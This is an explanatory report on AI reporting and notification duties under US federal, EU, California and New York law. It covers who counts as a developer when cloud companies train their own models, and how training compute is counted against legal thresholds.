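# Reporting and notification duties on AI developers, and how far they reach cloud companies that train their own models

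## Duties on the developer and duties on the supplier of computers

Reporting and notification duties on AI developers are legal obligations to tell a public authority or the public that a company has trained a powerful AI model, how the company tests and guards it, or what has gone wrong with it. The US federal government, the European Union, California and New York have all introduced such duties since 2023. Most of these duties depend on how much computation was used to train the model, and they fall on the company that trained it. Other rules and proposals apply to the company that supplied the computers. These work well enough when the developer and the supplier are separate companies, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon train models in their own data centres, which makes them both developer and supplier.

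### Training runs, clusters and hyperscalers

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computing job that sets the weights. Computers feed the model examples, measure how far its output is from the desired output, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times.

The arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition, and each such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total number of FLOP measures the work that went into the model. A similar abbreviation, FLOP/s, means operations per second and measures a machine's speed, much as litres per minute measure the flow from a tap rather than the amount of water in the bucket. These laws set their thresholds for models in total operations, at 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) or 10^26.

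*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, if the chips work at 34% of their peak speed. That looks somewhat high, because at the chip's usual peak rating of about 10^15 operations per second, about 38,000 chips would be enough with the same utilization and time.

Chips that share a training job constantly exchange intermediate results, so they need very fast links. Machines networked closely enough to work on one job form a computing cluster. A federal rule proposed in 2024 referred to machines "transitively connected" by data-centre networking, which means that each can reach every other, either directly or through other machines.

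Clusters of this size cost so much that many developers rent them. The largest providers are the hyperscalers, companies that own and run very large data centres. Heim and colleagues list Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Oracle, Alibaba, Tencent and Meta, though Meta keeps most of its computers for its own use. Several hyperscalers train leading models of their own, and others have had close partnerships with a developer, as Microsoft had with OpenAI when Heim and colleagues wrote.

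### Customer verification

A law on training can place duties on the developer or on the supplier of computers. A developer-side duty falls on whoever trains or releases the model, regardless of who owns the computers, though the statutes differ on exactly who counts as the developer. A supplier-side duty falls on the compute provider, the company that makes the computers available.

Customer verification is the supplier duty with the most literature behind it. Its proponents call it "know your customer", after the rule in banking. American banks have to establish who their customers are and who owns or controls them, monitor their accounts, and report suspicious activity to the government. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a similar scheme for computing. A provider would collect a customer's proof of incorporation,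 the names of its directors, and the identity of its beneficial owners, meaning people who exercise substantial control over the company or hold at least 25% of it. The provider would also ask in general terms what the computing is for, check the answers against government registries, keep records, and report any customer that fits a high-risk profile set by the government. The checks would apply only above a threshold of computation, so only a handful of customers would face them.

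A provider can apply such a threshold without reading anyone's code, because it bills by the chip-hour and chip-hours can be converted into operations. The method suits training better than the everyday use of finished models. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that verification at the training stage concerns large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, while use consists of huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by programs.

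The case for placing duties on suppliers rests on distrust of developers' own reports. Heim and colleagues argue that developers have growing incentives to obscure what they do, and that a supplier holds records the developer did not write. A supplier can also cut off a customer. Because each supplier serves several developers, an authority needs to deal with only a few firms.

Developers could evade reporting by splitting a job across several providers or countries, a risk that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes. Some bank customers did something similar, breaking their sums into smaller ones once banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day. Egan and Heim would have providers share information with one another to catch such splitting. A more important limit here is that providers' usage records, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*,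 do not cover computers on the user's own premises.

### The same training run on rented and on owned machines

A developer that trains a model on 40,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 34% of peak speed uses slightly more than 10^26 operations.

If the developer rents the machines, the contract specifies how many chips it gets, for how long, and how they are networked. From an invoice for 86.4 million chip-hours alone, the provider can work out that the developer could have run at most 3.1 × 10^26 operations, and about a third of that at ordinary utilisation. The provider is less certain what the operations were for. The developer may have trained one large model or a dozen small ones, or served a finished model to users. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably tell training from serving by signs such as the traffic between machines and the power they draw. Without access to the developer's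 code and data, it could not tell which data the developer used or which safety tests it ran.

When a developer trains a model on a cloud provider's computers, both companies have a record of the training run. A law can require the developer to report the run and the provider to report the customer. An official who receives only one of the two reports has grounds for an inquiry.

If the developer owns the data centre, the chips, the network, the 90 days and the power readings are the same, but there is no customer, and so no contract or invoice. The company that ought to verify the customer's identity would be verifying its own. An outsider such as the chip maker still knows how many chips it delivered, but not what they compute afterwards. Egan and Heim make this point about exported chips, whose use nobody can control once they have left the country.

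Proponents of supplier-side duties saw this gap. Heim and colleagues insist that a large technology company must not escape these duties by labelling its usage "internal provisions", and they chose the term "compute provider" partly to include firms like Meta that mainly supply themselves. Egan and Heim say more tentatively that it "could be desirable" for large technology companies to monitor and record their own internal use, and leave the matter to further research.

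Such an extension is sensible, but it would turn the supplier's duty into a developer's duty, because the company would be keeping records of its own training and handing them over when the law requires it. An authority would get more records from the company but would still have no second source to check them against.

A law can also require whoever owns a large enough computing cluster to declare it, whether the owner rents it out, trains on it or leaves it idle. The US federal government included such a requirement in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. According to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), the order covered certain powerful models, large computing clusters, and cloud services sold to foreigners. A hyperscaler training its own models fell under the provisions on models and clusters. The provision on cloud services did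 not apply to that training because no foreign customer was involved.

When a company declares a cluster, the authority learns where a large training run could take place, but not whether one has. The order set the threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at 34% of its peak speed, reaches 10^26 operations in about 34 days. A cluster half as fast would take about 68 days and would not have to be declared. Heim and colleagues accept that the threshold would miss some clusters capable of training the most advanced models. So for companies with their own data centres, most of what an authority can learn about a particular model has to come through duties on the developer.

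### Notifying, reporting, publishing and registering

Developer-side laws make four kinds of demand, and commentary often calls all of them "reporting".

To notify is to tell a named authority about a single event, such as a model crossing a threshold or an accident. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* puts notification of the Commission first among the extra duties for the most advanced models. If no notification arrives, the authority cannot tell whether nothing happened or somebody failed to report it.

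Periodic reports have fixed due dates, so a missing one attracts attention. The 2024 federal rule, still a proposal when the legal blog Inside Government Contracts described it, would have required quarterly reports on both actual and planned training runs. In New York, large developers will have to send summaries every three months on the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

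The Californian law summarised in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify and limit catastrophic risks, and every developer of a frontier model to publish a report before deploying it. These documents have no particular addressee, so rivals, journalists and the company's own engineers can compare them with what they know. But they see only what the company leaves in, and the law lets it redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

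Registration puts a company's name on an authority's list, so the authority knows which companies to expect the other documents from. It need not reveal anything about a particular model. New York has added registration to the other three. A company still has to come forward by itself, and if it owns its data centre, there may be no supplier whose records would identify it.

None of the four is a licensing requirement, so a company that has told the authority what the law requires does not have to wait for permission to train.

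### The four main instruments in December 2026

Only two of the four main instruments are fully in force. President Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, so it no longer provides a basis for the federal reports. The White House has since told AI companies that they must report security incidents, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* mentions no penalty and no way of monitoring compliance.

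In the EU, the duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those providers since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

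California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of that year, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws, but so far only through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute, and the state laws stand for now.

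| Instrument | Authority addressed | Compute threshold | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reports under Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act | Department of Commerce | Models: more than 10^26 operations. Clusters: more than 10^20 operations per second | No; order rescinded on 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | European Commission, through its AI Office | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Yes, since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
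| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, for incident reports | More than 10^26 operations | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | DIGIT, an office within the Department of Financial Services | More than 10^26 operations | Not until 1 January 2027; registration portal open since 10 November 2026 |

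## Who counts as the developer

The executive order, the EU AI Act and the two state laws each have their own term for whoever owes the duty. For most models, these terms all refer to the same company. They refer to different companies when one firm builds a model and another sells it, and it is debatable which company they cover when a laboratory and its data centre belong to separate companies.

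### The definitions side by side

| Law | Who can owe the duty | What creates the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | A company | Developing a dual-use foundation model, or demonstrating an intent to develop one |
| EU AI Act | A "provider": any person, company, public authority or other body | Developing a general-purpose model, or having one developed, and placing it on the EU market under its own name or trademark |
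| California, SB 53 | A "frontier developer": a person or company | Training a frontier model, or starting to |
| New York, RAISE Act | A "frontier developer": a person, company, joint venture or group acting in concert, outside government | Training a frontier model, or starting to, if someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York |

The order (Federal Register, 2023) defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that someone could easily modify to perform well at them. The order did not define "company", but the rule the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024) defined it to include any organised group of people, including universities and research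 centres. Under the proposed rule, a company would have to report if it conducted a training run above the threshold or planned one within six months.

Under the EU definition, a company is a provider only if it both develops a model and places it on the market. Placing a model on the market also covers some uses inside a company. The EU AI Act's *Article 52* requires "the relevant provider" to notify the Commission, so the duty falls on whoever meets this definition.

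The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, define a frontier developer in almost identical words, as a person who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, and who has used or intends to use enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company therefore becomes a frontier developer when training starts, before it has a finished model.

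None of these definitions depends on who owns the computers. The state laws come closest, since they refer to computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", but that wording covers rented chips as well as owned ones. The executive order dealt with the machines separately, by requiring companies to declare large clusters. The Commerce Department confirmed that a company with both a cluster and a model had to file both sets of reports. A cloud company therefore counts as a developer if it trains a model in its own data centre, but not if it only rents out the machines.

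### Affiliates and the revenue of a group

California and New York put heavier duties on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. In a corporate group, this includes the parent company, the developer's subsidiaries, and sister companies under the same parent.

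A laboratory with $20 million in revenue is far below the revenue threshold on its own. But if it belongs to a group with $200 billion in revenue, most of it from advertising and cloud services, it is a large frontier developer, because the group's revenue is 400 times the threshold. Unlike a small independent laboratory, it must then provide the safety framework and the summaries on internal use. It also faces civil penalties for failing to publish or report, which both laws impose only on large frontier developers.

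Without the group rule, a rich company could avoid these duties by moving its researchers into a subsidiary that sells nothing. The California Legislature meant the category for "well-resourced frontier developers", and a laboratory that can use its parent's data centres is well resourced even if it has no sales of its own.

Affiliates count only toward the developer's size. A sister company that sells advertising adds its revenue to the developer's total, but it does not become a frontier developer, because it has not trained a model. The EU definition of a provider has no revenue test.

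### Developers in other countries

The EU AI Act applies to any company or person that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments kept this clause. An American company that trains a model in its own data centre in Iowa and sells access to it in Europe is therefore a provider. Before placing the model on the market, it must appoint an authorised representative established in the EU to carry out its obligations. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from this requirement, unless the model has systemic risk.

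A model can also reach the EU indirectly, as when an American laboratory supplies it to another US company, which builds it into an application and sells the application in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the model is then on the EU market and the laboratory is its provider, unless the laboratory has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". In that case, the company selling the application becomes the model's provider.

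New York's law has a territorial limit, but SB 53 does not. The proposed federal rule depended mainly on where an organisation was formed, and would have covered entities organised under American law, including their foreign branches. An American company's London office would have counted, but apparently not a subsidiary incorporated in Britain, unless the parent itself conducted or planned the training run.

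### A laboratory that is a division of the cloud company

A division is not a separate legal entity, so the cloud company is the developer in all four cases. Under the executive order, it would have had to file both sets of reports. In the EU, it is the provider once it places the model on the market under its own name. In California and New York, its own revenue makes it a large frontier developer even without the affiliate rule.

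The legal texts leave little doubt that a cloud company is the developer of the models it trains. It cannot argue that its cloud business merely supplied machines to its research arm, because both are part of the same legal entity. New York also requires a large frontier developer to disclose every name under which it does business, so a laboratory with its own brand should appear in the disclosure.

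### A laboratory that is a separate subsidiary

When a subsidiary designs and runs the training, it is the frontier developer under California and New York law, and its parent's revenue makes it a large frontier developer. Owning the subsidiary does not by itself give the parent the same duties, but the parent may have them too if it "initiated" the training. Neither law defines "initiated", but it could cover a parent whose board ordered the run and whose engineers started it.

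Under the executive order, the subsidiary would have reported the model, and the parent, as owner of the data centre, would have reported the cluster. Because both reports would have come from the same group, the government would still not have had an independent second source.

In the EU, whether a parent company or its subsidiary counts as a model's provider depends on whose name is on the model. A subsidiary that sells the model under its own name is the provider, but if the parent has the subsidiary develop the model and then sells it under the parent's name, the parent is the provider. If the model carries both names, the Commission's guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment.

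The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office sole charge of supervising AI systems (the applications built on models) where the system and its model come from the same provider or the "same group of undertakings", according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the link as providers "in the same undertaking", which may be narrower. Under either wording, the change determines who supervises the applications but does not make a parent company the provider of its subsidiary's model.

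### An independent laboratory that rents from a shareholder

Some laboratories rent computers from a cloud company that also owns part of the laboratory. If the laboratory trains the model and sells it under its own name, the laboratory is the developer under all of these laws. The executive order would have required the cloud company to report its cluster, and the laboratory to report who owned the model's weights and who possessed them, which matters when the weights are stored on another company's machines.

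It is harder to tell whether the cloud company is an affiliate of the laboratory, because that depends on control, which neither state law defines. A majority of the shares would normally give control, but a 30% stake with a board seat and a long supply contract might or might not. This matters only for a laboratory whose revenue, combined with that of its other affiliates, is $500 million or less. Such a laboratory counts as large only if the cloud company controls it.

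New York's disclosure rules may not reveal a cloud company's stake in a laboratory. Only large frontier developers have to file a list of their owners. A laboratory that considers itself small, because it believes the cloud company has no control over it, would not file the list that might lead an official to disagree. A privately held large frontier developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, so a cloud company with a 30% stake would appear. If the developer is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%, and the same stake would not appear.

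The two companies may also plan and carry out the training together. New York's definition of a person includes a joint venture and a "group of persons acting in concert", so the state could treat them as a single developer. SB 53 has no such definition. In the EU, when a consortium has a model developed and places it on the market, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, though the provider may be the consortium itself.

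### A model built by one company and sold under another's name

If a retailer commissions a model from a laboratory and sells it under its own name, the retailer is the provider in the EU, since it had the model developed. In California and New York, the laboratory is the frontier developer, since it did the training. The executive order also applied to the laboratory, as the company developing the model. European and American authorities would therefore get information about the same model from different companies, and the retailer may know little about how the laboratory trained it.

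The American texts might still cover the retailer, because by commissioning the model it may have "initiated" the training or, under the order, demonstrated an intent to develop one. I would not rely heavily on either phrase, but a retailer that set the specifications and paid for the computing would be easier to bring under these texts than one that bought a finished product.

Licensing an existing model works differently from commissioning a new one. If a laboratory has an existing model and first supplies it on the EU market to a retailer, then under the Commission's guidelines the laboratory is the provider of the model. A retailer that builds the model into its own application may be the provider of the application. The contract may have to settle whether the retailer licensed an existing model or commissioned a new one, especially when a laboratory adapts an existing model for a single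 buyer.

The state laws have a gap when a finished frontier model is sold outright. A buyer that leaves the model unchanged has not trained it, so the buyer is not a frontier developer, while the seller remains one. New York requires a new disclosure statement whenever a frontier model changes owners, but it places the duty to file on large frontier developers. The penalty for operating without a disclosure statement applies more broadly, to "any person" with a "large frontier model", a term the law does not define. The penalty probably does not reach the buyer, because it applies only where the section requires a filing.

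### A cloud company that hosts or retrains someone else's model

A cloud company that only hosts a model is not its developer. In an example from the Commission's guidelines, a company uploads a model it developed to another company's online repository, and the company that developed the model is the provider. The state duties do not apply to a host either, because it has not trained a frontier model. The executive order, however, would have required a host to report a large enough computing cluster.

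It is harder to decide who counts as the developer when a company retrains someone else's model. The Commission's view is that most changes to a model should not create a new provider. Under its guidelines, a company that modifies another's model, called a downstream modifier, becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats the significant change as the test and the fraction as a rule of thumb. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

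If a modifier does not know how much compute the original developer used and cannot estimate it, it must instead use a third of the general threshold, which for a model with systemic risk is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. For an original model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, a modifier that knows the figure can use up to about 6.7 × 10^25 before it meets the criterion, which is 20 times as much.

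The new provider has to document only its modification and the data it used. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot foresee the risks of such a large change. The original provider keeps its own duties, so both companies may owe them, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out.

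The one-third rule never applies to the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) states that any later training by that provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's development. A cloud company that retrains a laboratory's model at the laboratory's request is therefore not a downstream modifier. It can be unclear who is modifying a model when a customer retrains it through an online interface. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

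California and New York have no one-third rule. Their total for a frontier model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On a broad reading, a company that retrains someone else's model inherits the compute of the original run. On a narrow reading, it is a frontier developer only if its own compute passes the threshold, because the definition refers to computing power that "the person has used". The two readings can give opposite results:

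| Operations in the original run | Operations added by the modifier | EU guidelines | State laws, broad reading | State laws, narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^24 (0.5% of the original) | Not a provider | Frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |
| 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 (37.5% of the original) | Provider | Frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |

The narrow reading fits the words better. It also keeps small firms from becoming frontier developers just by modifying a very large open model, which fits the California Legislature's aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The proposed federal rule reached a similar result more directly. It counted fine-tuning as training but required a report only if the run itself exceeded the threshold.

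But under the narrow reading, a parent and its subsidiary could train a frontier model together without either of them owing the duties. This would happen if the two companies in the second example were related in that way. The finished model has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model, but neither company has used enough to be a frontier developer. New York could argue that the two acted in concert and count as one person. California would have to rely on SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, and it must consider how easily outsiders can verify who is covered.

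## Compute thresholds and how training compute is counted

The European and American compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and the laws differ on which operations count. A model can therefore be covered by EU law but not by California's, and whether a model near a threshold is covered may depend on how its developer counts.

### The EU and American thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A chess program or a weather model is not general-purpose, however much compute its training took, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

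The provider of a model above 10^25 can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, since a model that needs them still poses the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

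The US federal and state thresholds of 10^26 count integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer can't avoid them by switching to integer arithmetic. The 2023 executive order also had a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

Under California's and New York's definitions of a frontier model, a developer cannot exempt a model above the threshold by arguing that it is harmless, and an official cannot add a dangerous model that falls below it.

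### Which operations count

Developers rarely stop training a model after the original run. They fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, selected set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Some of the training data may be synthetic, meaning another model wrote it. A developer may also use distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger "parent" model.

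| Operations spent on | EU, under the Commission's guidelines | California and New York | Federal proposal of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Later fine-tuning by the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes, but run by run |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, except for training separate scoring models | Yes | Yes, but run by run |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes, unless the data are publicly accessible | No express rule | No express rule |
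| Training the parent model in distillation | No | No express rule | No express rule |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | No | No express rule | No express rule |

Under the Commission's general rule, providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including computation whose output they discard. If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the operations for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. If it makes a model by merging the weights of several others, it adds up the training compute of all of them.

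Compute used for research does not count as training compute if the research helps only through what people learned from it. Compute used for evaluations and for red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, does not count either. Excluding them avoids penalising developers for thorough testing.

The distillation rule leaves a larger gap. Suppose a company trains a parent model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then a smaller model with 5 × 10^24. Generating private training texts for the smaller model with the parent takes another 10^24. Under the guidelines, the smaller model's total is 6 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold, although it may have inherited much of the parent's ability. The parent is above the threshold, but the company has a provider's duties for the parent only if it places that model on the EU market.

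The state laws also count "other material modifications" of an earlier model, but a distilled model is usually a new model rather than a modified one, so the parent's training probably does not count under those laws either. It is less clear whether the operations used to generate synthetic data count. A regulator could treat them as part of the computing used for training, but a developer could reply that the legislature listed the additions it wanted and did not include data generation.

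### The two estimating methods

The Commission describes two methods for estimating training compute and lets providers choose their own method, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that speed the chips reached. Chips fall short of their peak speed because they wait for data, other chips, and repairs. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds up the results. If the chips are of different types, the developer uses a weighted average of their peak speeds.

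The architecture method ignores the machines and works from the model. For many large language models it comes to:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training, including repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

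Because the formula multiplies a model's size by the amount of training data, a small model can take more compute to train than a large one. The Commission's examples include a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another model has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The short formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are divided into parts and use only some of them at a time, so putting the full parameter count into the formula would greatly overstate their training compute. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) list complex architectures among the difficulties in estimating compute and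 call for standard methods.

An H100 chip does about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts operations in both formats equally, so a developer using the hardware method must take the peak speed for the format it used, or its estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

### A worked example

A company trains a language model on 20,000 H100 chips for 90 days, using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the hardware method gives:

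20,000 × 7.776 × 10^6 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

If the model is dense, has 500 billion parameters and trains on 20.5 trillion tokens, the architecture method also gives about 6.2 × 10^25 (6 × 500 billion × 20.5 trillion).

The model's estimated training compute is six times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which it passed on the fifteenth day of training. Even if the estimate is 30% too high, the true figure is still far above the threshold. The model does not yet count as a frontier model under California or New York law.

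The company then uses reinforcement learning. The model generates 30 trillion tokens of attempted solutions, at about two operations per parameter per token, which takes 3 × 10^25 operations. The company trains the model on the best 3.3 trillion of those tokens, at six operations per parameter per token, which takes another 10^25. The total is now about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just above the American threshold.

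Three quarters of the reinforcement learning compute went into generating attempts rather than adjusting the model. If the company counted only the adjustments, its total would be 7.2 × 10^25 and it would have no duties as a frontier developer. The state laws include computing "for" reinforcement learning, and the attempts are an essential part of that, so counting them is the better reading. An estimate only 2% above the threshold would still be open to dispute, and the state definitions have no margin of error.

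The company's plans also matter, because the state definitions cover a person who "intends to use" enough computing power. The company became a frontier developer when training began if it had planned the reinforcement learning from the start, or later if it decided to add that step only after seeing the finished model. Under the federal proposal, it might never have had to report the model, since neither the original run nor the reinforcement learning exceeds 10^26 operations by itself.

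### Who has the figures when the developer owns the chips

A cloud provider knows enough about a customer's machines to calculate training compute with the hardware formula. When the developer owns the data centre, the chips' peak speed is public, but only the developer has all the other figures in the two formulas. A chip maker's sales figures help little, and they are no help for models trained on the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

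An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the length of the run could still narrow the range of possible training compute. At full speed, 20,000 H100s would do about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days with 16-bit numbers. To stay below the EU threshold, they would have to run at under 6.5% of their peak, leaving most of their capacity unused. To pass the American threshold in the original run alone, they would have to exceed 65%, which is unusually high. For a run of this size, the developer's private figures therefore hardly affect whether the model passes the EU threshold, but they can determine whether it passes the threshold in California and New York, especially once reinforcement learning is added.

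The Commission requires a notifying provider to give its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how it calculated it. Erben and colleagues discuss a check that officials could use, which is to ask for one estimate based on hardware and another based on architecture and compare them. A company hiding a run would have to falsify two sets of records consistently. But both sets would come from the company, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a cloud provider's bill.

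### Is compute a good trigger?

Even supporters of compute thresholds accept that compute is an imperfect measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) acknowledges that some models trained with large amounts of compute may pose little risk and some trained with much less may pose a significant risk.

Efficiency gains make this worse over time. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. An ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would then take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, well below the American threshold, and would fall below the European one a year later. Meanwhile, as chips get faster and more companies can afford 10^25 operations, a fixed threshold also covers more models that are far from the most advanced. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a comment that many models are probably already above the EU threshold, while the Chinese laboratory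 DeepSeek has reached frontier capabilities with less compute.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computation when people run it. A model with 200 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10^14 operations to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first reasons through a problem for 100,000 tokens, it needs about 100 times as many, and on hard problems the answer may be much better. None of these laws counts that computation toward the model's total, because it comes after training. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they can do for a user with a large budget.

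The main defence of compute thresholds is that they only have to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes compute as a trigger for further scrutiny, such as reporting and evaluations. Mistakes are acceptable in this kind of filter as long as they have minor consequences. For example, a company that notifies the European Commission of a harmless model loses some staff time and can contest the classification.

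Another advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it in advance. A company has to reserve thousands of chips months ahead, so it knows roughly how many operations it will use before it knows what the model can do. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate compute before the large training run starts. Capability tests cannot replace this estimate because they need a model to test, though developers can forecast some results from smaller models.

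Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring ability directly. The authority would combine a model's scores on several standard tests, in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, into one weighted score and compare it with the score of a reference model it has chosen. This would catch an efficient or distilled model that a compute threshold misses. But once the leading models approach full marks on a test, it no longer separates them, and the authority has to find new tests. A developer could also train its model for the tests, or put less effort into them to stay below the threshold.

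A compute threshold is therefore easiest to justify when the law uses it as a first filter and lets someone correct the result. The EU has that power, at least formally. California and New York can do little about a highly capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations until their legislatures change the definition.

### Regulating by company instead

Another approach is to decide which companies are covered, rather than which models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. One trigger they suggest is a company's annual spending on AI research and development. A company above the limit would owe duties for its work on advanced AI as a whole.

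The strongest argument for attaching the duties to the company is that many of the risks come from how it works. Its security determines whether outsiders can steal a model's weights, and its managers decide whether to act on a worrying test result. A company may have dozens of models in progress, some distilled from others and some that it will never release. Under this approach, officials would not need to settle where one model ends and the next begins, or whether reinforcement learning took a model past 10^26 operations. A small firm with an unusually efficient model would also know that it was exempt.

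A threshold based on company spending is in some ways a good fit for regulating hyperscalers. They spend so much that it would almost certainly cover them, and they could not avoid it by splitting a training run into smaller ones. Listed companies also publish audited accounts, while nobody audits their figures for training compute.

The accounts are of limited use because a large technology company usually reports its research spending as a single figure, which may include phones, search, warehouses and self-driving cars along with AI. A law based on total research spending would also catch drug companies and car makers. If the law counted only AI spending, it would need its own accounting rules, and the company would initially decide which engineers and machines to count as AI.

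The figure would also depend on who owns the data centre. The 90-day run in the example takes 43.2 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, a laboratory without its own chips would record about $86 million. A hyperscaler that charged its own laboratory $1 an hour would record about $43 million for the same work. Without a rule on internal prices, a spending limit would be more lenient on companies that use their own chips than on those that rent.

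A trigger based on the company rather than the model can also miss a capable newcomer. A laboratory that builds on published methods may produce a dangerous model on a modest budget, and if the trigger is based on the previous year's spending, a new company can train its first large model before the law covers it. Even when a company is covered, someone still has to decide which of its models need testing, and that requires some measure of the models themselves.

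California and New York already combine compute and revenue tests. Compute determines who is a frontier developer, and the $500 million revenue test determines which of them owe the heavier duties. Revenue is easier to check than research spending, but it is a worse guide to what a young laboratory can do. A laboratory that has raised $3 billion and sells nothing could train a frontier model and still avoid the heavier duties, unless a company with enough revenue controls it. The choice between revenue and research spending matters little for the hyperscalers, which are far above any plausible limit on either.

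### The reviews of the thresholds

The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the 10^25 figure when technology makes that necessary. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without repeating the full legislative process. It can also use delegated acts to add benchmarks to the compute test.

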